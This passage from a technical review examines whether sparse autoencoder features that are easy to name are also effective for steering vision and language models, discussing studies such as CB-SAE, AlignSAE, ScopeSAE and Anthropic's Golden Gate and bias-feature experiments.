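| | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with DINOv2 | UnCLIP |
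|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 36.26% | 33.07% | 30.84% |
| Only interpretable | 19.87% | 23.35% | 14.53% |
| Only steerable | 25.03% | 23.75% | 42.76% |
| High on both | 18.84% | 19.82% | 11.88% |
| High on both if the scores were independent | 16.98% | 18.81% | 14.43% |
| Phi | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

In the first column, 38.71% of features are above average for interpretability and 43.87% for steerability. If the two scores were independent, 0.3871 × 0.4387, or 16.98%, would be above average on both. With perfect agreement, the share would be 38.71%, and with complete opposition it would be zero. The actual share, 18.84%, is slightly more than independence predicts. Phi is the correlation between two yes-or-no properties:

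$$\phi = \frac{0.1884 - 0.1698}{\sqrt{0.3871 \times 0.6129 \times 0.4387 \times 0.5613}} \approx 0.08$$

The small share of features that score high on both properties is therefore not evidence that the two conflict. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of features have little direct use for explanation or control, but splitting features at the average will always put many of them below the threshold. When they lowered the steerability threshold to 0.173, the score of CLIP's own neurons, the share of features that passed both tests rose from 19% to 29%, and phi was about 0.05.

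The association is negative only for UnCLIP, which is also the only case where the steering test doesn't use the label. Because UnCLIP produces images, Kulkarni and colleagues compared each steered image with the 16 images that activated the feature most. The shared label may explain the slight positive association in the other two columns. But the UnCLIP experiment also used a different CLIP model and a different similarity measure, and steering sometimes produced images that were mostly noise. Scoring LLaVA's features without their labels would help distinguish these explanations.

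### How selection produces a cost without opposition

If the underlying scores were normally distributed, the counts for LLaVA with CLIP would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.12. Suppose we keep the best 10% of features from such a dictionary. Measured in standard deviations above the average, the features we keep would score:

| Keep the top 10% by | Interpretability | Steerability |
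|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1.76 | 0.21 |
| Steerability | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Sum of the two | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Because the two scores have a correlation of 0.12, selecting the top tenth of features on one score raises the other by an average of 0.12 × 1.755 = 0.21 standard deviations. Selecting on the sum of the scores raises each by 0.748 × 1.755 = 1.31 standard deviations, since each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1 + 0.12)/2} = 0.748$ with the sum.

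Selecting features only for interpretability therefore gives up 1.10 standard deviations of steerability compared with selecting on the sum of the two scores. The features chosen for interpretability still steer slightly better than average because the two scores are positively correlated, so this loss is not evidence of a trade-off between them.

### Pruning on one score or on both

Kulkarni and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They kept 30,000 of the 65,536 features, chosen by interpretability, by steerability or by the sum of the two scores, and then added about 2,200 supervised features to replace some of what they had removed. The last column shows how often CLIP classified ImageNet photographs correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations:

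| Features kept by | Interpretability | Steerability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.154 | 0.203 | 74.07% |
| Interpretability | 0.233 | 0.220 | 73.39% |
| Steerability | 0.167 | 0.269 | 70.99% |
| Sum of the two | 0.244 | 0.250 | 73.78% |

They conclude that prioritising either score loses some of the other, which is true compared with pruning on the sum of the two. Compared with no pruning, selecting on either score raised both, as expected for a weak positive correlation.

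Interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.167 when they selected for steerability, probably because of the supervised features, which are highly interpretable. If those features scored as they did in the main version, the other 30,000 would average about 0.156, almost the same as before pruning. Selecting for steerability therefore seems to have left interpretability unchanged.

Selecting for interpretability alone should give the most interpretable features, but the resulting dictionary scored 0.233, below the 0.244 from selecting on the sum. Either the scores used for pruning differed from those used for evaluation, or the supervised features turned out much worse in this version. Differences of about 0.01 in this table are therefore weak evidence.

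### Adding features for chosen concepts

The supervised features also address the problem that a dictionary may have no feature for a concept someone needs. The labels CLIP-Dissect gave the SAE's features included 72.8% of the 4,729 visual concepts on one list. They included only 28% of the 20,000 most common English words, though many of those words don't describe anything visible.

Kulkarni and colleagues call their combined method a concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE). After pruning, they freeze the remaining features and add one new feature for each concept on the user's list that those features don't cover. If $v$ is CLIP's activation vector, the new features have activations $c = E(v - b)$, and the full reconstruction is

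$$\hat v = D'z' + b + D_c\,\sigma(c)$$

Here $D'z'$ is the contribution of the retained SAE features, and $E$ and $D_c$ are the encoder and decoder of the new layer. The function $\sigma$ keeps only the five strongest concepts. Three losses train the new layer:

- **Reconstruction** penalises the difference between $v$ and $\hat v$, to make up for what pruning removed.
- **Interpretability** trains the encoder so that each new feature's activations match CLIP's own scores for its concept, which means that nobody has to label the images.
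- **Steerability** trains the decoder. It passes the reconstruction back through the new encoder and penalises any difference between the resulting activations and CLIP's scores.

The steerability loss is computed without running LLaVA or UnCLIP. It rewards a decoder direction that the new encoder can read, but a direction can be perfectly readable without affecting later layers, as the sensor example showed. Adding this loss raised steerability by only 2.9%.

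The results for each group of features were:

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, other features at zero | Steerability, other features as for a white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Supervised | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The supervised features are more interpretable than the retained ones (0.323 against 0.238) but less steerable (0.231 against 0.263). This difference may not reflect a trade-off, because the comparison favours the retained features on steering: Kulkarni and colleagues had selected them partly for steerability. The supervised features also had to represent concepts that the retained ones had missed, which may be harder. They did better than the original SAE's features on both properties.

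The whole dictionary's average scores on both properties also rose, almost entirely because pruning removed the lowest-scoring features. The retained features alone average 0.238 and 0.263, and adding the supervised ones changes these averages to 0.244 and 0.261. The retained features were frozen, so none of them became easier to name or better for steering.

Removing those features increases the reconstruction error. When Kulkarni and colleagues set features to zero one at a time, the error rose by an average of 0.000016 for features low on both scores, 0.0000039 for features high on both, and 0.0000014 for features that were only interpretable. This doesn't fit their description of the low-scoring features as largely inactive. The reconstruction seems to depend most on features that are hard to name.

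Kulkarni and colleagues report average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across the three models. The steerability average should be about 12.2%, because the 14.0% reported for LLaVA with DINOv2 is the sum of the increases in its two steerability scores (7.3% and 6.8%) rather than their mean. Steerability gains also varied widely, from 27.5% on LLaVA with CLIP to 2.1% on UnCLIP. For 1,329 concepts that had a supervised feature in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP dictionaries, the correlation between the LLaVA and UnCLIP steerability scores was only 0.06. A feature's steerability therefore seems to depend heavily on the model that uses it and on the test.

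### Training separately for detection and control

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method for language models. They finetuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, then trained an SAE with 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved ones, which they call slots. Each slot stands for one kind of fact, such as a person's birth date, university or employer.

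After ordinary SAE training, the method adds three losses. An alignment loss makes the right slot the most active for each question. A decorrelation loss discourages the ordinary features from carrying the same information as the slots. An answer loss trains the slots to help predict the answer.

To measure detection, Yang and colleagues counted how often the right slot was the most active. To measure control, they asked about one fact while steering with the slot for another. For example, they asked when someone was born while steering with the "university" slot, and the model answered "Wesleyan University". A swap succeeds only if the model gives the correct fact for that person, which is stricter than producing any university. At layer 6, with new question wordings for the detection test, the results were:

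| Training | Right slot most active | Successful swaps | Best steering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No alignment loss | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| No answer loss | 17% | 72% | 100 |

Random choice would find the right slot 17% of the time. Without the decorrelation loss, the slots still detected their facts fairly well but gave almost no control, presumably because other features carried the same information. Without the answer loss, detection was no better than chance, yet steering with the slots still worked in 72% of cases at a very high coefficient. This is surprising, because the alignment loss was still in place. (The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8% for the full method, but the detailed results give 85%.)

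Detection and control therefore depended on different parts of the training, and a method that optimised only one could easily have failed at the other. But they didn't conflict, since the version trained with all the losses did best on both.

Yang and colleagues trained a second SAE on harder questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The right slot was always the most active, but swaps succeeded in at most 7.86% of cases, compared with about 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. They suspect that changing one token's activations at one layer can't redirect a calculation that draws on all the earlier tokens. Both experiments used a small model, artificial questions and concepts fixed in advance, so they show what supervision can achieve under favourable conditions.

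### Penalising large weights

Some changes to training affect both interpretability and steerability without labels. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. The two SAEs, trained on Pythia-70M, each had 16,384 features, with 40 active per token.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 300 working features, had a language model describe them, and steered with each described feature on three prompts. A judge rated whether the output had moved towards the description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, while the average automated interpretability score hardly changed.

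The apparent gain in steerability came with a drop in the number of working features, from 16,384 to 1,699. Of the 300 features sampled from the SAE with the penalty, only 185 received a valid description, compared with all 300 from the other SAE. The researchers left the other 115 out of the steering test. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 13.0% to 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to rule out chance.

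The dictionary with the penalty also has far fewer features to steer with. Multiplying the success rates by the estimated number of features with valid descriptions gives about 140 successes per prompt, compared with about 1,040 without the penalty. The penalty therefore looks more like pruning than a way to improve individual features. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalised dictionary with an unpenalised SAE of the same size.

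### Training on the model's output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) followed up Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion of training SAEs to preserve the model's output. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, they replaced the original activations with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the model unchanged. The training loss was the KL divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

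An SAE trained this way could produce the right output through computations the original model doesn't use. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained another version that also has to reproduce the activations in later layers. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active features per token to reach a given level of predictive accuracy. The SAE trained only on the output needed 28, and the version also trained on later activations needed 37 and was slightly more accurate. Much of what an ordinary SAE learns therefore seems to matter little for the output.

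This training didn't lower interpretability in the version with the extra loss, though it should have if features that matter to the output were harder to name. Braun and colleagues compared about 200 features from this version with about 200 from ordinary SAEs of similar L0 and found no difference in automated interpretability scores. Compared with features from ordinary SAEs of similar predictive accuracy, this version's features were easier to interpret at layers 2 and 6 and about as easy at layer 10.

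Braun and colleagues showed that the dictionary as a whole preserves the model's output with fewer active features. They did not measure steerability, and their result doesn't mean any one feature steers reliably. Their features were also less crowded than those of ordinary SAEs, so steering with them might need larger coefficients but affect fewer other features.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did measure both properties. Its method keeps the usual reconstruction loss but changes which activations the SAE learns from. For each token, it picks whichever of several layers matters most to the model's next prediction. It scores the layers by activation times gradient, as Shu and colleagues did for features, using the log-probability of the next token. A single SAE then learns from the chosen vectors.

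On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model judged 100 random features from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.44 for ScopeSAE and 4.15 for an ordinary TopK SAE trained on one layer. To test steering, Zeng and colleagues found features that were more active on either helpful or harmful responses, then amplified or suppressed them and had a judge compare the new response with the original. These were the shares of comparisons in which the judge preferred the steered response:

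| | Amplify helpful | Suppress helpful | Amplify harmful | Suppress harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Above 50% | Below 50% | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| ScopeSAE | 62.5% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 62.9% |
| TopK | 26.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

ScopeSAE was the only one of five SAEs to move in the expected direction in all four tests. But the samples seem to have been small. The percentages are consistent with 40 to 70 comparisons each, which would give margins of error of about 12 to 15 points. The tests measure whether a response got better or worse overall, so they don't show whether the features produce what their names suggest.

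ScopeSAE reconstructed activations less accurately than the TopK SAE, with a normalised error of 0.24 compared with 0.13. Zeng and colleagues argue that much of what ScopeSAE leaves out is irrelevant or harmful to the prediction, because the model predicted the next token better with ScopeSAE's reconstruction than with the original activations.

### What features with a single meaning cost

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, offer a theory of why easily named features might make reconstruction worse. They compare an SAE's L0, its reconstruction error and its polysemanticity, which measures how far its features are from matching single concepts. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the true concept directions and the SAE has $m$ features with directions $d_i$, the polysemanticity is

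$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

It is 0 if every feature lines up with one concept. A feature that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally contributes 0.5 to the average.

Their first theorem is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the smallest achievable L0 for a given error, or the smallest achievable error for a given L0. This is true of any added constraint, so the useful part of the theory is about when a stricter limit raises these minimums. In their simplified model, that depends on how often concepts occur together.

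Suppose that 60% of inputs contain yarn and needles, 10% contain only yarn, and 30% contain only weather. Each concept has its own perpendicular direction, and the SAE has room for two features:

| Features | Average error | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn; needles | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Yarn; weather | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Yarn and needles together; weather | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first dictionary misses the weather, and the second misses the needles. The third is wrong only when yarn appears alone, because it then adds needles that aren't there. It has the lowest error and ties for the lowest L0, so training would favour it over either dictionary with one concept per feature. The mixed feature would lose its advantage if yarn and needles rarely appeared together.

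Mencattini and colleagues don't claim that these exact trade-offs apply to real SAEs, since their model assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that each feature contains a concept either fully or not at all. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that features with low interpretability contributed most to reconstruction, which is consistent with a trade-off of this kind.

They also tried to check existing measures of interpretability against the theory. They expect an SAE with both a lower L0 and a lower error than another to have more polysemantic features. Among TopK SAEs for a Gemma model, the automated interpretability score contradicted this expectation in 89% of such pairs, which they take as a sign that the score is unreliable.

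That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem is about the best possible SAE under each pair of limits. A higher L0 and a higher error allow more concepts to have their own features, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this. The SAE may just be worse, in which case its lower interpretability score would be correct.

The example suggests one way the score could miss polysemanticity. A language model could describe the mixed feature as "knitting supplies" and predict its activations well, because yarn and needles usually appear together. Mencattini and colleagues did not test steering, but the mixed feature in the example would be worse for adding only needles, because it would always add yarn as well. Separating the two concepts would make the features more precise for both naming and steering, but it would raise L0 or make the reconstruction less accurate.

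## Case studies of steering with features chosen for their names

Most of the studies so far scored hundreds or thousands of features at a time. Other researchers have picked a few features, usually for their names, and looked closely at what happens when they amplify them. These cases help to separate three failures that an average steering score combines:

- The name is wrong, so the feature produces something other than what the name suggests.
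- The name correctly describes what activates the feature, but steering with it has a different effect.
- Steering has the expected effect, but the output gets worse in other ways.

A case counts directly against the idea that interpretability predicts steerability only if the feature's name is correct but steering with it doesn't have the effect the name suggests. If the name is wrong, the feature needs a better description. Damage to the output is a side effect of the intervention, and steering with features that nobody can name might cause it too.

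### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, 65% of which never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, in several languages.

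When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

The feature's name came only from the texts that activated it, and the steering worked in conversations where the feature would normally have been inactive. Bricken and colleagues had shown similar effects in a one-layer model, but here the edit had to pass through half of a large model. Some features for more abstract concepts also behaved as their names suggested. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that responds to errors in code. Amplifying it made the model produce a false error message for correct code, while setting it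 to a negative value made the model ignore a real bug.

These examples show that a feature's name can predict the effect of steering with it in a large model, but not how often it does. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, and warned that the four were not representative. Even if the bridge feature had been picked at random, one success in one attempt would give a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate.

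Their comparison with another steering method has a similar limitation, in that they chose its seven concepts because steering with the features had already worked. They compared those features with steering vectors built from one or two pairs of example texts. Only the features worked for five of the concepts, and the two methods did about equally well for the other two.

The bridge feature's name also describes its weak activations badly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found weaker activations on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. This matters more for detection than for steering, because steering at ten times the maximum activation is far above that weak range.

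They mentioned that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but had seen no evidence of it. Anthropic reported some evidence five months later.

### Features for bias and politics

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 features from the same model, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 times its highest activation. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. To measure the intended effects, they used BBQ, a test of nine kinds of social bias, and questions about abortion and immigration.

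Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a feature that did nothing would also leave accuracy intact. The range therefore shows where steering preserves general ability, but not whether it has the intended effect there.

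Within that range, some features had the effects their names suggested. Raising the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, while raising the "left-wing political ideologies" feature reduced it by 47. Two features for neutrality and balance tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories.

Other effects were harder to predict:

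| Feature raised from −5 to 5 | What changed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6 points |
| A feature about immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9 points |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |

Steering with the anti-abortion feature had the effect its name suggests, but it also caused a shift on immigration. In limited tests, Anthropic found that prompting had comparable side effects on these topics. The shift on immigration may therefore come from the model associating certain political views with each other, rather than from anything specific to the feature.

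The immigration feature's small effect isn't clearly a failure either. The feature is named for a topic, but the test measures which side the model takes. A feature could make the model talk about immigration constantly without changing the model's position.

The "gender bias awareness" feature activates on discussions of gender bias, which justifies the topic in its name but not the word "awareness". Anthropic notes that its labels describe topics and don't show whether a feature will increase or reduce bias. The rise in gender bias is therefore at least partly a labelling problem. The rise in age bias is a better example of a correctly named feature having an unexpected effect, because the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

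Chance could also account for some of the smaller effects, though it is unlikely to explain a shift of 50 points. The two bias tests cover 11 kinds of bias, so the 29 features give 319 combinations in which a surprising result could appear. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, which they warn adds noise.

### A replication on an open model

Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with a separate SAE of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. The features' names were Neuronpedia's automated labels.

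Both claims held for some features. One at layer 18, with the name "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. At a coefficient of 2, it wrote about coffee. Features for sadness, lists and phrases such as "would have" also steered as expected. (These coefficients multiply the feature's direction directly, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's.)

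Several features had the wrong name. One at layer 29, named "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, supposedly about Morocco, also responded to words such as "morsel" and "morals". When they amplified it, the model continued "My day starts" with a passage that kept mentioning the morning.

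The labels in these examples were wrong, but the examples are not evidence against a connection between what a feature detects and what it does. Both features acted on the same letters they responded to, so someone who had described them correctly could have predicted the results.

A few cases come closer to showing a correctly named feature with a different effect. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", a tennis feature changed the model's answer from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. The pigeon feature never had its named effect on this prompt, but its label is so odd that it may be wrong.

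Small changes in single outputs are also weak evidence. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, yet the unsteered model continues "My favorite drink is" with recipes for mojitos in one of their tables and memories of drinking them in another.

The layer and coefficient made a large difference. Three features at different layers had exactly the same name, "references to coffee". The researchers steered with each on the same prompt about a favourite drink:

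| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mojitos, then coffee | Mojitos | Mojitos |
| 5 | Repeats "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Mojitos |
| 10 | List of coffee words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 20 | List of coffee words | Mostly fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments | Repeats "beans" and "shops" | Fluent text about coffee |
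| 50 | Gibberish | List of coffee words | Breaks down after a few words |

At layer 6, no coefficient in the table produced a fluent answer that was mainly about coffee. The layer-19 feature worked at a coefficient of 5, while the layer-29 feature still had no visible effect at that value. Scale may explain part of this difference, because Ronge and colleagues found larger activations in deeper layers, so the same coefficient may be a smaller change relative to the activations there.

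The layer-29 feature is the one that responds to "coff". Someone who tested it only with this prompt would have concluded that its name was right. Only the funeral prompt exposed the mistake. Context also affects when a feature activates. A feature named for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to phrases such as "cup of poison". Amplifying it made the model write about water or wine, which fits a feature for drinking better than one for coffee.

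### The cost of amplifying refusal

Even a feature with the intended effect may have drawbacks that make it impractical. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They chose features by their effects rather than their names. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, which gave fewer than 100 candidates. Then they amplified candidates and measured how often the model refused other harmful requests. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

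They compared steering to a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering. Wild Guard contains harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo is a method for getting a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. GSM8K consists of math word problems.

| | No steering | System prompt | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
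| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature made the model more likely to refuse, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On Wild Guard, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the feature held at 10, and 28 at 12. An accurate name for the feature's effect would therefore be "refusal", not "recognises harmful requests".

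Steering also damaged abilities unrelated to refusal. At a steering strength of 12, MMLU accuracy fell to 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Refusals can't explain this drop, because O'Brien and colleagues found none on the benchmark questions. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain it either, because they added that error back after each edit.

They suggest that features for refusal may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought. The loss in accuracy may also come from the size of the edit. In their preliminary tests, steering with this feature mostly began to change the output only at strengths above 10, and at 10 MMLU accuracy had already fallen by ten points.

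### Steering compared with prompting

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a wider range of behaviours with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. When a user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses a value for each feature. It therefore selects features by what they detect, not by their names, and may edit several at once.

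The researchers tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models had to explain their reasoning before answering. A language model rated each response for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour, both on scales up to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, neither | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
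| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, neither | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it also lowered accuracy much more. In the worst case, steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect broken formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, though they found that these responses were usually incoherent as well.

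Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. That is reasonable for someone who needs to preserve accuracy, and it agrees with the large advantage for prompting in AxBench. But on the 70B model, prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so its accuracy was measured when behaviour had barely changed. A fairer comparison would adjust prompting and feature steering until they changed behaviour equally, then measure accuracy. They also tested only the tool's default steering strength, and a weaker setting might have done less damage.

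In both this study and O'Brien and colleagues', output quality falls as the steering effect gets stronger. That loss of quality would lower a feature's AxBench steering score. But neither study tests whether interpretable features reduce quality more than others do. To test this, researchers would have to amplify features with clear and unclear names until their effects were equally strong, then compare the loss in output quality.

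### Why hand-picked features can't settle the question

How researchers choose features can explain much of the difference between their conclusions. Templeton and colleagues displayed features that were easy to interpret, while Ronge and colleagues looked for cases that would test the limits of Anthropic's claims. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses. That is a good reason not to rely on an untested feature, but examples selected in either way can't show how often steering succeeds or fails.

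Researchers would need to test up to about 385 randomly chosen features to estimate a rate to within five percentage points. They would also need to check each feature's label against new texts before steering, to avoid counting bad labels as unexpected effects. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* came close to this number with a random sample of 300 features, but its success rate doesn't show whether failures came from bad labels or unexpected effects.

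Testing for a trade-off also requires features that are hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of clearly named features steer well. This would suggest a conflict between interpretability and steerability if 40% of vaguely named features steered well, but a positive association if only 5% did.
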